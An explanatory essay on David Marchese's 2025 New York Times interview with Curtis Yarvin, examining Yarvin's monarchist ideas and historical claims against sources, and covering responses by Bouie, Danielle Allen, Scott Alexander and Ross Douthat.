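# The 2025 New York Times interview with Curtis Yarvin, and what Ross Douthat and others made of his ideas

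## Who Curtis Yarvin is and who interviewed him

On 18 January 2025, two days before Donald Trump's second inauguration, The New York Times published David Marchese's interview with Curtis Yarvin, *Curtis Yarvin Says Democracy Is Done. Powerful Conservatives Are Listening* (2025). Yarvin is an American blogger and software developer who wants to replace American democracy with a monarch who has the powers of a company's chief executive. He had argued for this online since 2007, mostly in relative obscurity. By the time of the interview, he had admirers close to the incoming administration, and Vice President-elect JD Vance had mentioned him publicly.

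Marchese is a host of "The Interview", a Times series of long conversations with a single guest. He spoke with Yarvin twice, and the paper published the two conversations as an edited text and a podcast episode of about 52 minutes. The wording differs slightly between the two. On the podcast, Yarvin says that his ideas travel through younger staffers who "kind of, you know, swim in this very online kind of soup"; The Bulwark's *Curtis Yarvin's Cranky Yearnings* quotes a version without the hesitations. In both versions, Marchese's introduction warns that some people find Yarvin's historical references distorted and cherry-picked, and on the podcast he adds "just plain inaccuracy" to the list.

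Marchese also said on the podcast that he had known Yarvin's work for years but had mostly seen it as an example of growing anti-democratic sentiment in particular corners of the internet, too fringe to take seriously. He wanted to interview Yarvin because of who was now listening to him, which meant he "can't be so easily dismissed anymore". Besides Vance, Marchese named Michael Anton, an incoming State Department official who had discussed with Yarvin how an "American Caesar" might come to power, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who calls Yarvin a good friend.

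Marchese argues with Yarvin from the start. He first asks why democracy is so bad and why a dictator would solve the problem, and Yarvin responds by talking about Franklin Roosevelt, the Articles of Confederation and Alexander Hamilton. Marchese compares this to asking a man what he had for breakfast and hearing about the first cultivation of cereals. Later he calls the historical background "obfuscating rather than illuminating" and asks for shorter answers. The exchange is lively but leaves Yarvin little room to set out a system, so readers who want his terms defined have to go back to Yarvin's blog.

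### Ross Douthat and his podcasts

Ross Douthat did not conduct this interview. He is a conservative Catholic writer and a critic of Trump who became the Times's youngest columnist in 2009 and stayed until August 2026. How strongly he opposes Trump is a matter of opinion, and Steven L. Taylor, in Outside the Beltway's *Douthat Moves to TV* (2026), calls him "marginally anti-Trump". The Jesuit Bill McCormick, in *Ross Douthat and the case for the Catholic lay intellectual* (2026), ranks Douthat's religious writing above his political writing and credits him above all with showing that Catholicism is still an intellectually serious way of understanding the world.

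In January 2025 Douthat co-hosted The New York Times' weekly podcast *Matter of Opinion* with Michelle Cottle and Carlos Lozada. His interview with Andreessen, "How Democrats Drove Silicon Valley Into Trump's Arms", came out there on 17 January, one day before Marchese's interview with Yarvin. Andreessen belongs to what commentators call the tech right, the Silicon Valley investors and founders who moved towards Trump around the 2024 election. The two interviews therefore cover related subjects, and Marchese plays a clip of Andreessen praising Yarvin.

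Douthat introduced his own New York Times show, *Interesting Times*, on 6 April 2025, promising weekly conversations on topics including the future of democracy around the world (The New York Times, 2026). Within a month he had interviewed Jonathan Keeperman, whose firm Passage Press publishes Yarvin's books. In *The New York Times Launders Another Fascist*, Phillips (2025) called it a softball interview that glossed over misogyny, racism and antisemitism.

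Yarvin is not among the guests in the programme's listings from its launch to the end of May 2026. Douthat's last episode as host, with Bryan Johnson, an entrepreneur who hopes to avoid dying, was released by The New York Times on 13 August 2026. Guest hosts have run the programme since, and Yarvin is not a guest in any of the episodes listed up to 19 November 2026. Douthat moved to the CBS programme "60 Minutes" as a correspondent. In October he also took on a weekly column at The Free Press, as Katz reported in *Ross Douthat Joins The Free Press as Weekly Columnist* (2026). Douthat argued directly with Yarvin in an October 2025 Times column on whether the kind of ruler Yarvin wants would govern well.

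### Yarvin's career

Yarvin was born in 1973 into a secular and liberal family. His father was an American diplomat, and Yarvin told Marchese that both his parents were career employees of the federal government, which he wants to dismantle. He skipped three grades, joined a Johns Hopkins University study of mathematically gifted children in 1985, and graduated from Brown University in 1992. He then began a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, but left after a year and a half for a job at a technology company.

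Yarvin's politics began with the libertarianism of Silicon Valley in the 1990s. He read Ludwig von Mises and Murray Rothbard, economists of the Austrian School, which prefers deduction from first principles to the study of data, a preference he kept. He then read writers who thought democracy fails, among them the Victorian essayist Thomas Carlyle and the German-born libertarian Hans-Hermann Hoppe. By his own account, the turning point came during the 2004 presidential election. He believed the accusations that a group of Vietnam veterans had made against the Democratic candidate, John Kerry, and expected Kerry to drop out. When Kerry didn't, Yarvin began looking for other things he thought respectable opinion had wrong, including democracy.

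Yarvin started the blog Unqualified Reservations in 2007 and wrote it until 2014 as Mencius Moldbug, a pen name that combines the name of a Confucian philosopher with "goldbug", slang for someone who puts his faith in gold. The first article, "A formalist manifesto", proposed that a society should openly recognise who holds power in it and treat that power as property. Much of his later writing is hard to interpret because he fills his arguments with jokes and, as the scholar Joshua Tait has pointed out, admits to lying to his readers. In the interview, Marchese brought up a passage about locking unproductive members of society in a room forever and said he hoped it was satire.

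Yarvin has argued that white people have inherently higher IQs than black people, and that some races are better suited to slavery than others. He disputes that these claims make him a racist or a supporter of slavery. In 2016, the programming conference LambdaConf invited him to speak about his software. Five speakers and several sponsors withdrew over his views.

The software is Urbit, a network of personal servers meant to let people run their own computing without a central provider. Yarvin began it in 2002 as a personal project. In 2013 he co-founded a company, Tlon, to develop it, with funding from the venture capital firm of Peter Thiel, a Republican donor. He largely stopped updating the blog that year. He left Tlon in 2019 and returned in 2024, after which several of its top employees resigned.

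Since 2020 Yarvin has written a Substack newsletter, Gray Mirror, where he continues to argue for monarchy under his own name. By June 2025 it was the platform's third most popular history publication. In *The unbearable emptiness of Curtis Yarvin*, the journalist Zack Beauchamp (2026) recalls that about fifteen years earlier Yarvin was "a fun curiosity", interesting but mostly irrelevant. Beauchamp writes that this changed once Yarvin began to influence people such as Vance and Thiel.

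### The terms

**Neoreaction** is the movement that grew from Yarvin's blog in the late 2000s. Its members reject democracy and the idea that people are equal, and some, following the British philosopher Nick Land, call the movement the Dark Enlightenment. Yarvin first called his own project "neoreactionary" in 2008. He advised readers against ordinary activism because he thought progressivism would fail if the right stopped opposing it. He wanted a complete "reboot" of the state rather than gradual reform.

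Neoreaction overlaps with post-liberalism, the view on the right that the state should use its power for conservative ends rather than accept liberal limits on it. Both camps think liberal government has failed. But Yarvin is an atheist who has favoured same-sex marriage, freedom of religion and the private use of drugs, while most religious conservatives would use a stronger state for very different purposes.

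**The Cathedral** is Yarvin's name for the universities and the mainstream press, which he believes hold the real power in America. He argues that professors and journalists teach progressive doctrine to the public much as a church teaches its faith, and that elections change little because voters and officials have already absorbed it. He told Marchese that people in his circle share the view that The New York Times and Harvard are not "divinely inspired". Marchese reminded him that he worked for one of the institutions Yarvin wants to dissolve.

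**RAGE** stands for "Retire All Government Employees", Yarvin's plan to dismiss the civil service. In a 2012 talk, he presented the plan and said that if Americans wanted to change their government, "they're going to have to get over their dictator phobia". In his view, the permanent bureaucracy answers to Congress, and a president can block or disrupt things but can't change what the government is. He argues that a ruler who wants control must therefore clear out the agencies and start again.

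Marchese asked whether his tone on this had softened. Yarvin said his thinking had not changed at all. He said the agencies should be wound up like a company that goes out of business, and that the new regime should treat their staff with particular respect, because after a victory "these are your people now".

**Neocameralism** is his early design for the state that would follow. It is named after cameralism, the doctrine of state administration in Frederick the Great's Prussia. The country would become a joint-stock company, whose shareholders would choose an executive with total power over the government and could dismiss him at any time. Yarvin expects the profit motive to produce order and good services, and cites Dubai and Singapore as places that already work somewhat like this.

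He also expects such a state to stay small, because he thinks governments grow when several institutions share sovereignty. Tait describes the imagined result as "a radical libertarian utopia with maximum freedom in all things except politics". Residents without shares would have no vote and could respond to bad government only by leaving. The only formal check would be the shareholders' right to dismiss the executive.

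**The CEO-monarch** is a ruler who would run the state from the top down, as a chief executive runs a company. Marchese told his listeners that "CEO" is basically Yarvin's "friendlier term for a dictator". Yarvin did not much resist the comparison, though he called "dictator" a pejorative word whose meaning he was unsure of and preferred to speak of "national CEOs". He uses "monarchy" broadly, counting any ordinary company as a little monarchy and several American presidents, above all Roosevelt, as monarchs.

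## Yarvin's claims about history and how they hold up

Yarvin defends the CEO-monarch mostly with examples from history. Marchese told him he reads history selectively, and several critics said the same after the interview was published. Steven Taylor, in Outside the Beltway, found Yarvin's lessons from history lacking. The columnist Jamelle Bouie replied at length in the Times on 22 January 2025, in *The Dubious History of America's Most Famous Monarchist*. Bouie argues that Yarvin gets basic history wrong while trying to look erudite, and that he is really a flatterer who tells rich men they deserve to rule.

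Some of Yarvin's remarks on method support the charge. A 2014 Baffler essay by Corey Pein, reprinted by China Heritage, quotes him as saying that with primary sources, often "it takes only one to prove your point". But one document can show only that something happened, not that it was typical, and most of his claims in the interview are about what was typical. Yarvin also told the Substack writer Carson Becker that history is first a narrative and only then a recitation of facts, and that true facts arranged in a wrong story only make a falsehood more compelling. Many historians would agree with that. Not all his opponents suspect bad faith. Emptywheel's *Introduction To Series On Curtis Yarvin*, though hostile to him, assumes that he has read the material he cites and has tried to be honest.

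### Roosevelt as a national chief executive

When Marchese asked why democracy is so bad, Yarvin began with Franklin Roosevelt's first inaugural address, from March 1933. He said he sometimes reads its last ten paragraphs aloud, and that in them Roosevelt "essentially says, hey, Congress, give me absolute power, or I'll take it anyway". According to Yarvin, Roosevelt then did take that much power. Yarvin also called Washington, Lincoln and Roosevelt "national C.E.O.s" who ran the government from the top down. Marchese took him to mean that America has already had something like a dictator and need not fear another, and Yarvin agreed.

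In the last ten paragraphs of his *Inaugural Address* (1933), Roosevelt says he will recommend measures to Congress, which may pass those or devise its own, and that he will seek their adoption "within my constitutional authority". If Congress does neither and the emergency is still critical, he will ask it for "broad Executive power to wage a war against the emergency", as great as he would have in an invasion. He never says that he will take this power if Congress refuses. Bouie calls Yarvin's summary "flatly untrue", and he is right about the threat.

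But Bouie makes the speech sound tamer than it is. He leaves out the sentence just before the ones he quotes, where Roosevelt says the need for action "may call for temporary departure from that normal balance" between president and Congress. In the same ten paragraphs, Roosevelt also compares Americans to "a trained and loyal army" ready to submit their lives and property to discipline. Hillsdale College's *FDR Inaugural Address*, an introduction to the text, concludes that Roosevelt was asking the public to trust him with unspecified extraordinary powers. That is a fair reading, and Yarvin could have defended it without inventing an ultimatum.

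Roosevelt did get much of what he wanted. Sargent's (1972) doctoral dissertation on his first months in office, *The Hundred Days*, quotes the New Republic's judgement that no legislature in modern history had yielded more completely to a head of state. Sargent himself calls the session a mixed success. Congress forced a compromise on veterans' payments, and other compromises weakened the farm programme and federal relief grants. Roosevelt opposed the Glass–Steagall banking reform until the end, but its sponsors got it through Congress and he signed it.

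His later defeats were larger. In 1935 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the National Industrial Recovery Act, the centrepiece of his first year, and the volume for 1935 in *The Public Papers and Addresses of Franklin D. Roosevelt* (1938) is titled *The Court Disapproves*. In 1937 he tried to add justices to the Court, and a Senate with a huge Democratic majority blocked the plan. The left-wing critic Macdonald (1939) complained that Congress had accepted the president's cut in work relief but rejected the spending programme he said would make up for it. Earlier in 1939, as Macdonald also records, Roosevelt had signed a relief bill of $725 million and immediately asked Congress for another $150 million, which he would not have had to do if he had held absolute power.

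Yarvin's other evidence is a 1933 Cabinet meeting, which he knows from the diary of Harold Ickes, the interior secretary. He sees it as an example of Roosevelt acting as a chief executive. In his telling, the labor secretary, Frances Perkins, produced a list of public works, Roosevelt dismissed the New York projects on it as worthless, and everyone agreed to fix the bill and pass it through Congress.

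Roosevelt did take a close interest in such lists. Time's *Billions for Building*, reporting on the first projects he approved that year, described him telling Ickes that the list was "Still too big!" before the two cut it further. But an act of Congress had authorised the $3.3 billion they were spending, and Roosevelt (1933) cited it in *Executive Order 6198* as his authority for putting Ickes in charge. Even Yarvin's version ends with a bill going to Congress.

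Perkins remembered having to push for the programme. In the oral history held by Columbia University, she says she raised public works at every Cabinet meeting, though the budget director, Lewis Douglas, opposed them. When the bill was nearly ready, she told Roosevelt that he had to decide that afternoon whether to keep public works in it, and she thought he was partly stalling. Sargent, going by Ickes's published diary, concludes that Cabinet meetings settled little policy anyway. Perkins's account helps Yarvin most when she recalls the attorney general arguing that a president could do anything in an emergency, just as in a war. She adds that Congress had specifically permitted the emergency powers in question.

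The other two presidents don't fit the description any better. Washington's treasury secretary, Alexander Hamilton, whom Yarvin compares to a start-up founder, had to bargain with his opponents in Congress to get the federal government to take on the states' debts. Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the protection against imprisonment without a court's review, and stretched his war powers further than any president before him. But he also ran for re-election during the war and for a time expected to lose.

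Yarvin now cites Roosevelt's presidency as a precedent for monarchy, but on his early blog he blamed a "Roosevelt dictatorship" for destroying the older American conservatism, according to emptywheel's *The Beginnings of Curtis Yarvin*. Roosevelt was a forceful president with a large majority in Congress, but voters could remove him and judges could overrule him. He is therefore not an example of a ruler who governed well without those checks, which the case for monarchy needs.

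### Kings, dictators and the wars of religion

Marchese also raised the record of actual dictators, naming several modern ones. Yarvin replied that Hitler and Stalin belong to the democratic revolution, and that Europe between 1000 and 1750 saw nothing like the violence of the democratic age. His case for monarchy depends more on this claim than on anything about Roosevelt. As The Bulwark explains, Yarvin is a monarchist because he puts order first. If kings did not keep order better than elected governments, he loses his main reason for wanting a king.

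In absolute numbers, the twentieth century was the deadliest in history, but it also had far more people, and its governments had railways, machine guns and bombers. As a share of population, the older wars look much worse. Emperors, kings and princes fought the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648 mostly on German soil, and on the usual estimates the Holy Roman Empire lost between 15 and 35 percent of its people, chiefly to hunger and disease. Poland, among the worst-hit countries in the Second World War, lost about a sixth. Everyday life under the kings was violent too. Historians who have studied late medieval court records put murder rates at many times those of western Europe today.

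Yarvin and Marchese also argued over the Huguenots, the Protestants of Catholic France. In August 1572, with many Huguenot nobles in Paris for a royal wedding, King Charles IX and his council approved the killing of their leaders. Crowds then murdered Protestants across the city, and the killing spread to about a dozen other cities. The St Bartholomew's Day massacre, as it is known, killed an estimated 5,000 to 30,000 people. In 1685, Louis XIV, whose power was about as absolute as any European king's, revoked the edict tolerating Protestants, and well over 100,000 of them fled.

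A monarchist could answer that the massacre happened under a weak crown, and that a strong king, Henry IV, ended the French religious wars by issuing the Edict of Nantes in 1598. The period does offer evidence that a capable king could stop a civil war. But Louis XIV, also a strong king, later revoked the edict because he wanted to, and no one could stop him. Blaming religion rather than kingship for these wars doesn't help the monarchist either, because fanaticism could then excuse democracies as well as kings.

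Whether Hitler and Stalin belong to the democratic revolution depends on what "democratic revolution" means. Both claimed to rule for the people and mobilised the masses in a way no medieval king attempted, so the idea that they needed an age of popular politics has some merit. But neither owed his power to a democratic majority. The Nazis never won more than 37 percent in a free national election before President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor, and Hitler then abolished free elections. The Bolsheviks lost the 1917 vote for a Constituent Assembly and shut the assembly down after a single sitting, years before Stalin took over their party.

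Even if Yarvin were right about the kings, their record would not show that a CEO-monarch would govern well. A king in 1500 had to deal with a church he did not control, nobles with their own soldiers, and assemblies that could refuse him taxes. Yarvin wants to remove the modern equivalents of those limits and give one man control of a modern state. Such a ruler would look more like the dictators on Marchese's list than like a medieval king. Yarvin used to take this danger seriously. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out*, in the late 2000s he admitted that twentieth-century dictatorships were horrifying, and speculated about new kinds of autocracy.

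### Slavery and the Civil War

Marchese read Yarvin a line from his blog, where Yarvin had written that it is very hard to argue that the Civil War "made anyone's life more pleasant", even the lives of the slaves it freed. (Yarvin's term was "the War of Secession".) "Come on," Marchese said. Yarvin told him to look up slave narratives. He mentioned a recent historian's estimate that about a quarter of the freed people died between 1865 and 1870, which Yarvin thought was too high. When Marchese pressed him, Yarvin said that by "anyone" he meant a population group, not individuals, and that living conditions for African Americans in the South were "absolutely at their nadir between 1865 and 1875".

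Patrick Young, who writes about the period after the Civil War, reviewed these claims in The Reconstruction Era's *Curtis Yarvin “Historian” for Tech Bros*. He has read many slave narratives and says none describes life under slavery as better than life after escape. As Union troops advanced, few freed people went to Confederate territory to return to slavery, and once Black men could vote, they voted overwhelmingly for the party that had ended slavery.

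Young's description fits the accounts that escaped slaves wrote, but it is too sweeping for the interviews that government workers recorded in the 1930s. In some of those, former slaves recalled slavery fondly or said that times were harder afterwards. Most of them had been children in 1865. By the 1930s they were old and often destitute, and many were talking to white Southerners under segregation. Marchese made the essential point, that other narratives describe horrible brutality, and Yarvin answered, "Absolutely."

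Yarvin did not name the historian he cited, but Young suspects he meant Jim Downs, whose *Sick from Freedom* (2012) describes epidemics, hunger and official neglect among freed people. By Young's account, Downs wrote that at least a quarter of the former slaves got sick or died between 1862 and 1870. He put the deaths in the hundreds of thousands, whereas a quarter of the four million people held in slavery would be a million. Downs also did not argue that freed people had been better off as slaves. If Downs is the source, Yarvin presented a combined figure for sickness and death as a figure for death alone. He said he doubted the figure, but that did not correct the mistake.

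Young also checks the estimate against the census. He puts the Black population at 3.6 million in 1850, 4.4 million in 1860 and 5.4 million in 1870, or growth of about 22 percent in the first decade (he mistakenly writes 17) and 23 percent in the second. The 1870 total is a later official estimate. Census takers that year counted only about 4.9 million and missed many people in the South. The census is therefore strong evidence against a demographic collapse, but it doesn't show how many freed people died.

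Yarvin's claim that the years after the war were materially hard is better supported. Bouie accepts that there was deprivation but calls it a small burden compared with bondage. Freed people owned their own bodies, could marry as they chose and could keep their children. Young adds that they bought property, founded churches and labour unions, and travelled to find relatives whom slaveholders had sold away. Bouie argues that Yarvin has to treat human experience as if it were an estimate of income per head to say that all this made nobody's life more pleasant.

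Marchese said he couldn't believe he was arguing about this, and insisted that abolition was necessary. Yarvin then turned to the Civil War, pointing out that Brazil abolished slavery in the 1880s without one. That is true, and he could have made more of the example, since Brazil was a monarchy and its princess signed the law as regent. But Brazil freed its last slaves in 1888, 23 years after the United States, and any comparison should count those extra years of slavery. American slaveholders had also ruled out a peaceful end. Eleven states tried to leave the Union after Lincoln won an election promising only to stop slavery from spreading, and when he offered in 1862 to pay the loyal slave states for gradual emancipation, they refused.

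Pein quotes Yarvin calling slavery "a natural human relationship", like that of patron and client. This is different from the objection that war is a terrible way to end slavery, which is serious and has been made by people who hated slavery. The Hedgehog Review's *High Priest of the Dark Enlightenment* (2025), by Antón Barba-Kay, argues for refusing to debate Yarvin's claim, since free speech would gain nothing if people had to prove slavery wrong from scratch whenever someone doubted it. A case for monarchy doesn't need the claim, since someone can want a king and still strongly support emancipation.

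### Mandela and Breivik

Marchese also read out an old blog line in which Yarvin wrote that anyone who asks him to condemn Anders Breivik but adores Nelson Mandela perhaps has "a mother you'd like to fuck". Pein found the line in Yarvin's quarrel with a history professor at Swarthmore College, in which Yarvin praised colonial rule in southern Africa and suggested that black people had been better off under apartheid. Yarvin told Marchese that people react to Breivik in a "cartoonish way". He said the important question is what separates a terrorist from a freedom fighter, and that nobody should hold strong opinions on such cases without an answer.

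The question is fair, and the two men's records largely answer it. In July 2011 Breivik killed 77 people in Norway, eight with a bomb in Oslo and 69 at an island summer camp of the Labour Party's youth wing, most of them teenagers. Mandela helped found the armed wing of the African National Congress in 1961 and led it into a campaign of sabotage that was meant to avoid loss of life. He was in prison from 1962 to 1990. The organisation later killed civilians, most notoriously with a car bomb in Pretoria in 1983, and South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission held it responsible for gross violations of human rights. Mandela's admirers should know this, but it doesn't put him in the same category as Breivik, who hunted children.

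Breivik and Mandela also had different alternatives to violence. Breivik could vote, stand for office and publish his opinions, while Mandela lived under a government that denied black South Africans the vote and had banned his organisation in 1960. Most people who defend Mandela's turn to violence give this as a reason. Yarvin can't give that reason much weight, because he thinks the vote is worth very little to the people who have it.

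### Jane Austen and the vote

Marchese asked whether people had less liberty under kings, and brought up women. Yarvin said women in a Jane Austen novel, long before they could vote, seem more or less all right. Marchese reminded him that these women are desperate to marry because they have no other source of income. Yarvin asked whether that never happens in the twenty-first century, and added that Austen's characters belong to a class that lives on unearned money.

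This is a small and lucky class to judge by. The servants who cook the Bennets' dinners barely appear in *Pride and Prejudice*. Even the members of this class are not secure. The Bennet sisters will lose their home when their father dies, because the estate must pass to a male relative. Their friend Charlotte Lucas marries that relative, a man she doesn't respect, to secure a home. In Austen's England a wife's earnings and most of her movable property went to her husband, and if they separated he had the stronger claim to the children.

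Yarvin then accused Marchese of confusing freedom with power. He said that free speech is a freedom, while the right to vote is a form of power, and that gaining it did not necessarily make women's lives better. When Marchese asked whether it was good that women got the vote, Yarvin answered that he doesn't believe in voting at all. He said it gives most people an illusory feeling that they matter.

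The distinction is respectable and has some historical support. English wives gained control of their own earnings and property through laws of 1870 and 1882, which an all-male Parliament passed decades before any woman could vote for it. A government can therefore grant freedoms to people who have no share in power. But those laws removed restrictions on freedom in Yarvin's own sense, so the women in Austen's novels lacked more than the vote. Women also had to wait for men to change the law.

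Yarvin's monarchism depends on the claim that subjects can safely keep their private freedoms while the ruler holds all the power and they have no means of defending those freedoms. He could give up every other claim here and still be a monarchist. The Huguenots had a royal edict of toleration for 87 years, until a king revoked it.

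## Would a ruler with a chief executive's powers govern better?

Yarvin also argues for monarchy by pointing to companies. He told Marchese that democracy is not so much bad as "very weak", in the printed wording that Astral Codex Ten quotes, and cited the continuation of mass immigration, which he said strong majorities oppose. He asks people to look around the room, and says that companies, which he considers little monarchies, made nearly everything in it. He says Apple makes good laptops and asks his listeners to imagine one from the "California Department of Computing". He also compares SpaceX with NASA, and says that ships and aircraft always have a captain because safety depends on it. He concludes that a chief executive picked at random from the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, would run Washington much better than the people who run it now.

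Immigration is a weaker example than it sounds. Gallup found that 55 percent of Americans wanted less of it in 2024, but only 28 percent had said so in 2020, and the figure fell back to 30 percent in 2025. Still, plenty of supporters of democracy share Yarvin's frustration. The political scientist Steven Taylor, in Outside the Beltway's *The Anti-Democratic Impulse*, agrees that problems go unsolved even when public opinion is clear, and says one could call the electoral feedback loop broken. He wants reforms that would make elections more representative. Unpopular policies may show that democracy fails by its own standard, but a monarch who never faces voters would have less reason than Congress to do what most of them want.

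### Companies and states

Marchese objected that most start-ups fail, and Outside the Beltway makes the same point. Yarvin's random pick from the Fortune 500 avoids the problem only because a company has to succeed to get on that list, which excludes the bosses of companies that failed. Failure also does less harm in business. When a start-up closes, its investors lose their money and its staff look for other jobs, while the citizens of a failed state may have nowhere to go.

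Marchese also pointed out that Apple and Tesla had help from the government. NASA also helped SpaceX in December 2008, when the company was close to bankruptcy, by giving it a $1.6 billion contract to carry cargo to the space station. SpaceX has since built rockets far more cheaply than NASA, which is good evidence that a powerful boss can run an engineering project well. But a CEO-monarch would have no customer like NASA, which had decided what it needed and could have taken its money elsewhere.

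Marchese and Yarvin disagreed most about what a state is for. Marchese said that companies and states have different goals. Yarvin replied that a country is worth more when its people are productive, so a ruler who treats it as an asset has a reason to look after them. But such a ruler has much more reason to look after a healthy engineer than to look after someone who will always cost the state more than he pays in.

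Yarvin also appealed to Charles I, the English king who said at his execution in 1649 that the people's liberty lay in laws that kept their lives and goods their own, not in a share in government. But Charles himself had raised taxes without Parliament's consent and jailed men who refused to lend him money. His subjects' goods became safer once Parliament controlled taxation.

Taylor's best point is that a country can have a strong chief executive without a dictator. A prime minister with a parliamentary majority can carry out a coherent programme and still has to answer to voters. British prime ministers come close to having the command Yarvin admires, and they can lose it quickly. Liz Truss left office seven weeks into the job in 2022, after her budget alarmed the markets and her own party turned on her. If Yarvin wanted only speed and clear responsibility, a parliamentary system would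 give him most of what he wanted.

### Getting rid of a bad ruler

Yarvin's claim about the Fortune 500 concerns the typical chief executive. Even if he is right, a few terrible rulers can outweigh many good ones when nobody can remove them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that nine rulers in ten add 1 unit a year to a country's welfare and one in ten subtracts 20. The average effect would be a loss of 1.1 units a year.

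- **Nobody can remove the ruler.** Over ten years a good ruler adds 10 and a bad one subtracts 200. The average result is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11.
- **A good ruler replaces a bad one after a year.** The bad ruler subtracts 20 and the successor adds 9, which makes −11 for that decade. The average over all cases is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 11 = +7.9.

The second case overstates the benefit of elections by assuming that the successor is always good. If the country instead draws each replacement from the same pool, and again dismisses the bad ones after a year, the average falls only to about 7.7. But this result depends on voters being able to tell good rulers from bad. If they dismissed both equally often, the average would be −11 again, because bad rulers would still govern one year in ten.

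The argument depends on whether voters can recognise a disaster, which is easier than choosing the best candidate. Taylor, replying to a reader of Outside the Beltway, says that a good monarchy requires a good person, while democracy depends less on having the best person in charge. He thinks the question is which system is less prone to bad outcomes and more likely to correct itself.

Danielle Allen, a Harvard political scientist, put a similar case to Yarvin in a debate at the Harvard Faculty Club on 5 May 2025, before about 110 people. The main motion was that "concentrated executive authority" secures a society's long-term stability and flourishing better than democratic institutions do. Yarvin's publisher and a conservative student society organised the event. The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *Danielle Allen Participates in Debate at Harvard Faculty Club* (2025) stresses that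 the university neither sponsored nor endorsed it.

According to Harvard Magazine's *Danielle Allen Debates Far-Right Blogger Curtis Yarvin* (2025), Allen began by describing her family, who had campaigned for the rights of women and African Americans and believed that people need power over their own lives to thrive. She and her siblings did well, but some of her cousins suffered from gun violence, addiction and prison. Around 2009 she began to doubt that American democracy was keeping its promise. She now wants to end party primaries, which she thinks give parties power that belongs to the public. She saw a choice between renovating democracy and handing the country to "unaccountable CEO monarchs".

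Yarvin said much of this was abstraction. He said he had seen the government from inside as a child and it did not resemble Allen's description. His most concrete point was that members of the House of Representatives who seek re-election win 98 percent of the time. Allen agreed that this was a serious problem. Voters can still change who governs, though, since control of the House changed hands five times between 2006 and 2026.

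Neither speaker satisfied the students Harvard Magazine talked to. One had hoped Allen would "tear his premises to shreds" and show that individual rights produce good results. Another, who was taking Allen's seminar, complained that Yarvin had criticised Harvard and the handling of Covid without naming a single virtue of authoritarianism. Commentators disagreed about who had done better. American Reformer's *God and Curtis Yarvin at Harvard* admired Yarvin's wit and breadth of knowledge, while The Hedgehog Review described a "strangely one-sided non-affair".

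Allen's clearest answer, reported in The American Conservative's *At Harvard, the 'Cathedral' Clashes with Curtis Yarvin*, was "No absolute power is ever accountable." The next day, in her Wall Street Journal piece *Why I Debated Curtis Yarvin at Harvard*, she named what she thinks freedom requires, including the separation of powers, due process and a working national legislature. All of these let someone stop a ruler before he has done ten years of damage, and Yarvin himself once wanted a mechanism that would do the same.

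### The safeguards Yarvin dropped

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, accuses Yarvin of selling out. The young Yarvin thought a populist dictatorship would be worse than ordinary democracy. He compared such a regime to a gang, in which the dictator has to keep paying off or frightening the criminals beneath him because any of them might want his job. Yarvin called fascism reactionary politics with "cancerous tumors of democracy", and warned that a right-wing movement that sought power through ordinary politics might produce another Hitler.

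He therefore wanted a ruler who had never fought for power. Instead of campaigning, his followers would build an institution to rival the universities, one that always told the truth, and then a shadow government that people gradually came to trust more than the real one. A candidate would stand for office only after that, and only to hand power over.

In Yarvin's neocameralist state, a board of directors could dismiss the ruler on the shareholders' behalf. Every weapon in the country would need a cryptographic code to fire, and the directors' keys would override the ruler's, so they could force him out. The directors might live abroad or stay anonymous so that he couldn't arrest them. The country would be one of a patchwork of city-states, and people and money could easily leave a bad one for a better one.

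Alexander thinks that without these devices the comparison with companies fails. If Apple's chief executive kept all the profits, the shareholders could go to court, and the American government would enforce the judgment. If a president decided to murder the five richest billionaires and take their money, the police would be working for him. A company can do without a separation of powers because a state enforces its rules, whereas a state has to find some way to enforce rules against its own ruler.

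Alexander lists sixteen conditions that Yarvin once treated as vital and finds that the Trump administration meets none of them. That count is a little unfair, since a few of the conditions, such as reactionary blogs that attract no hostility, hardly matter, but the missing board matters a great deal. Alexander says he has never seen Yarvin explain why the old warnings no longer apply. He thinks Yarvin may only be following his old rule of submitting to whoever governs, but that more likely despair about the country led him to compromise.

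The original design also conflicts with Yarvin's own account of kingship. He wrote that a king's authority must be absolute because nobody appoints him: "If someone appoints him, that man is King." By that reasoning, the directors who appoint the ruler would be the real rulers, and the design gives residents no way to dismiss them. Yarvin hoped to keep the directors from quarrelling by giving them one measurable goal, the state's profit. Residents who brought in no profit could leave only if another city-state would accept them.

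### Douthat's answer

Douthat took an interest in these ideas long before the interview. The Point lists him among the readers of Yarvin's early blog. In an April Times column, Douthat (2016) asked for room for reactionary insight without "fantasies of enlightened despotism". In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What is neo-reaction?* (2016), he called reactionary thought "prone to real wickedness" but said it also contained real insights, including the fragility of order and the inevitable return of hierarchy. He thought such assumptions were perhaps "even often" right.

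Some neoreactionaries saw this as a chance to make their case. Pollack, in *Douthat and Reaction*, welcomed the column and quoted a reply by Mark Christensen of the neoreactionary site Social Matter. Christensen argued that rule by someone's personal judgement is unavoidable. Americans say that the Constitution governs them, he said, but it means whatever the Supreme Court decides, so the judges rule. He is right that laws need interpreters, but the judges have the final say only on legal questions. They don't command the army or set the budget, and they owe their seats to a president and the Senate.

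By the autumn of 2025 Yarvin had given up on the administration many people thought he had inspired. Boing Boing's *trumpworld court philosopher curtis yarvin thinking about how to flee the country* (2025) quotes him saying that the second Trump revolution "is failing because it deserves to fail". He expected Democrats to take revenge and was thinking about how to leave the country. According to The New Republic's *Trump Is Actually Failing Fast—and the Rabid MAGA Bigwigs Know It*, he complained that Trump had gone after one liberal judge when he should have been "getting rid of the whole legal system". Some of his opponents agree with his diagnosis, including the left-wing critic Carter (2026), who in *Curtis Yarvin Was Right About Everything* credits him with seeing that Trump's people had neither the historical knowledge nor the will to end American democracy.

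Douthat replied to Yarvin's post in the Times on 7 October. In the syndicated version, *An ideological revolution needs 12 years in power*, Douthat (2025) agrees that Trump is wasting his mandate and may be setting conservatives up for defeat in 2028. Yarvin thinks this is because Trump has used too little power, but Douthat thinks it is because Trump has pushed an unpopular kind of post-liberalism, using his power to impose tariffs and go after his enemies when voters had elected him to bring down inflation.

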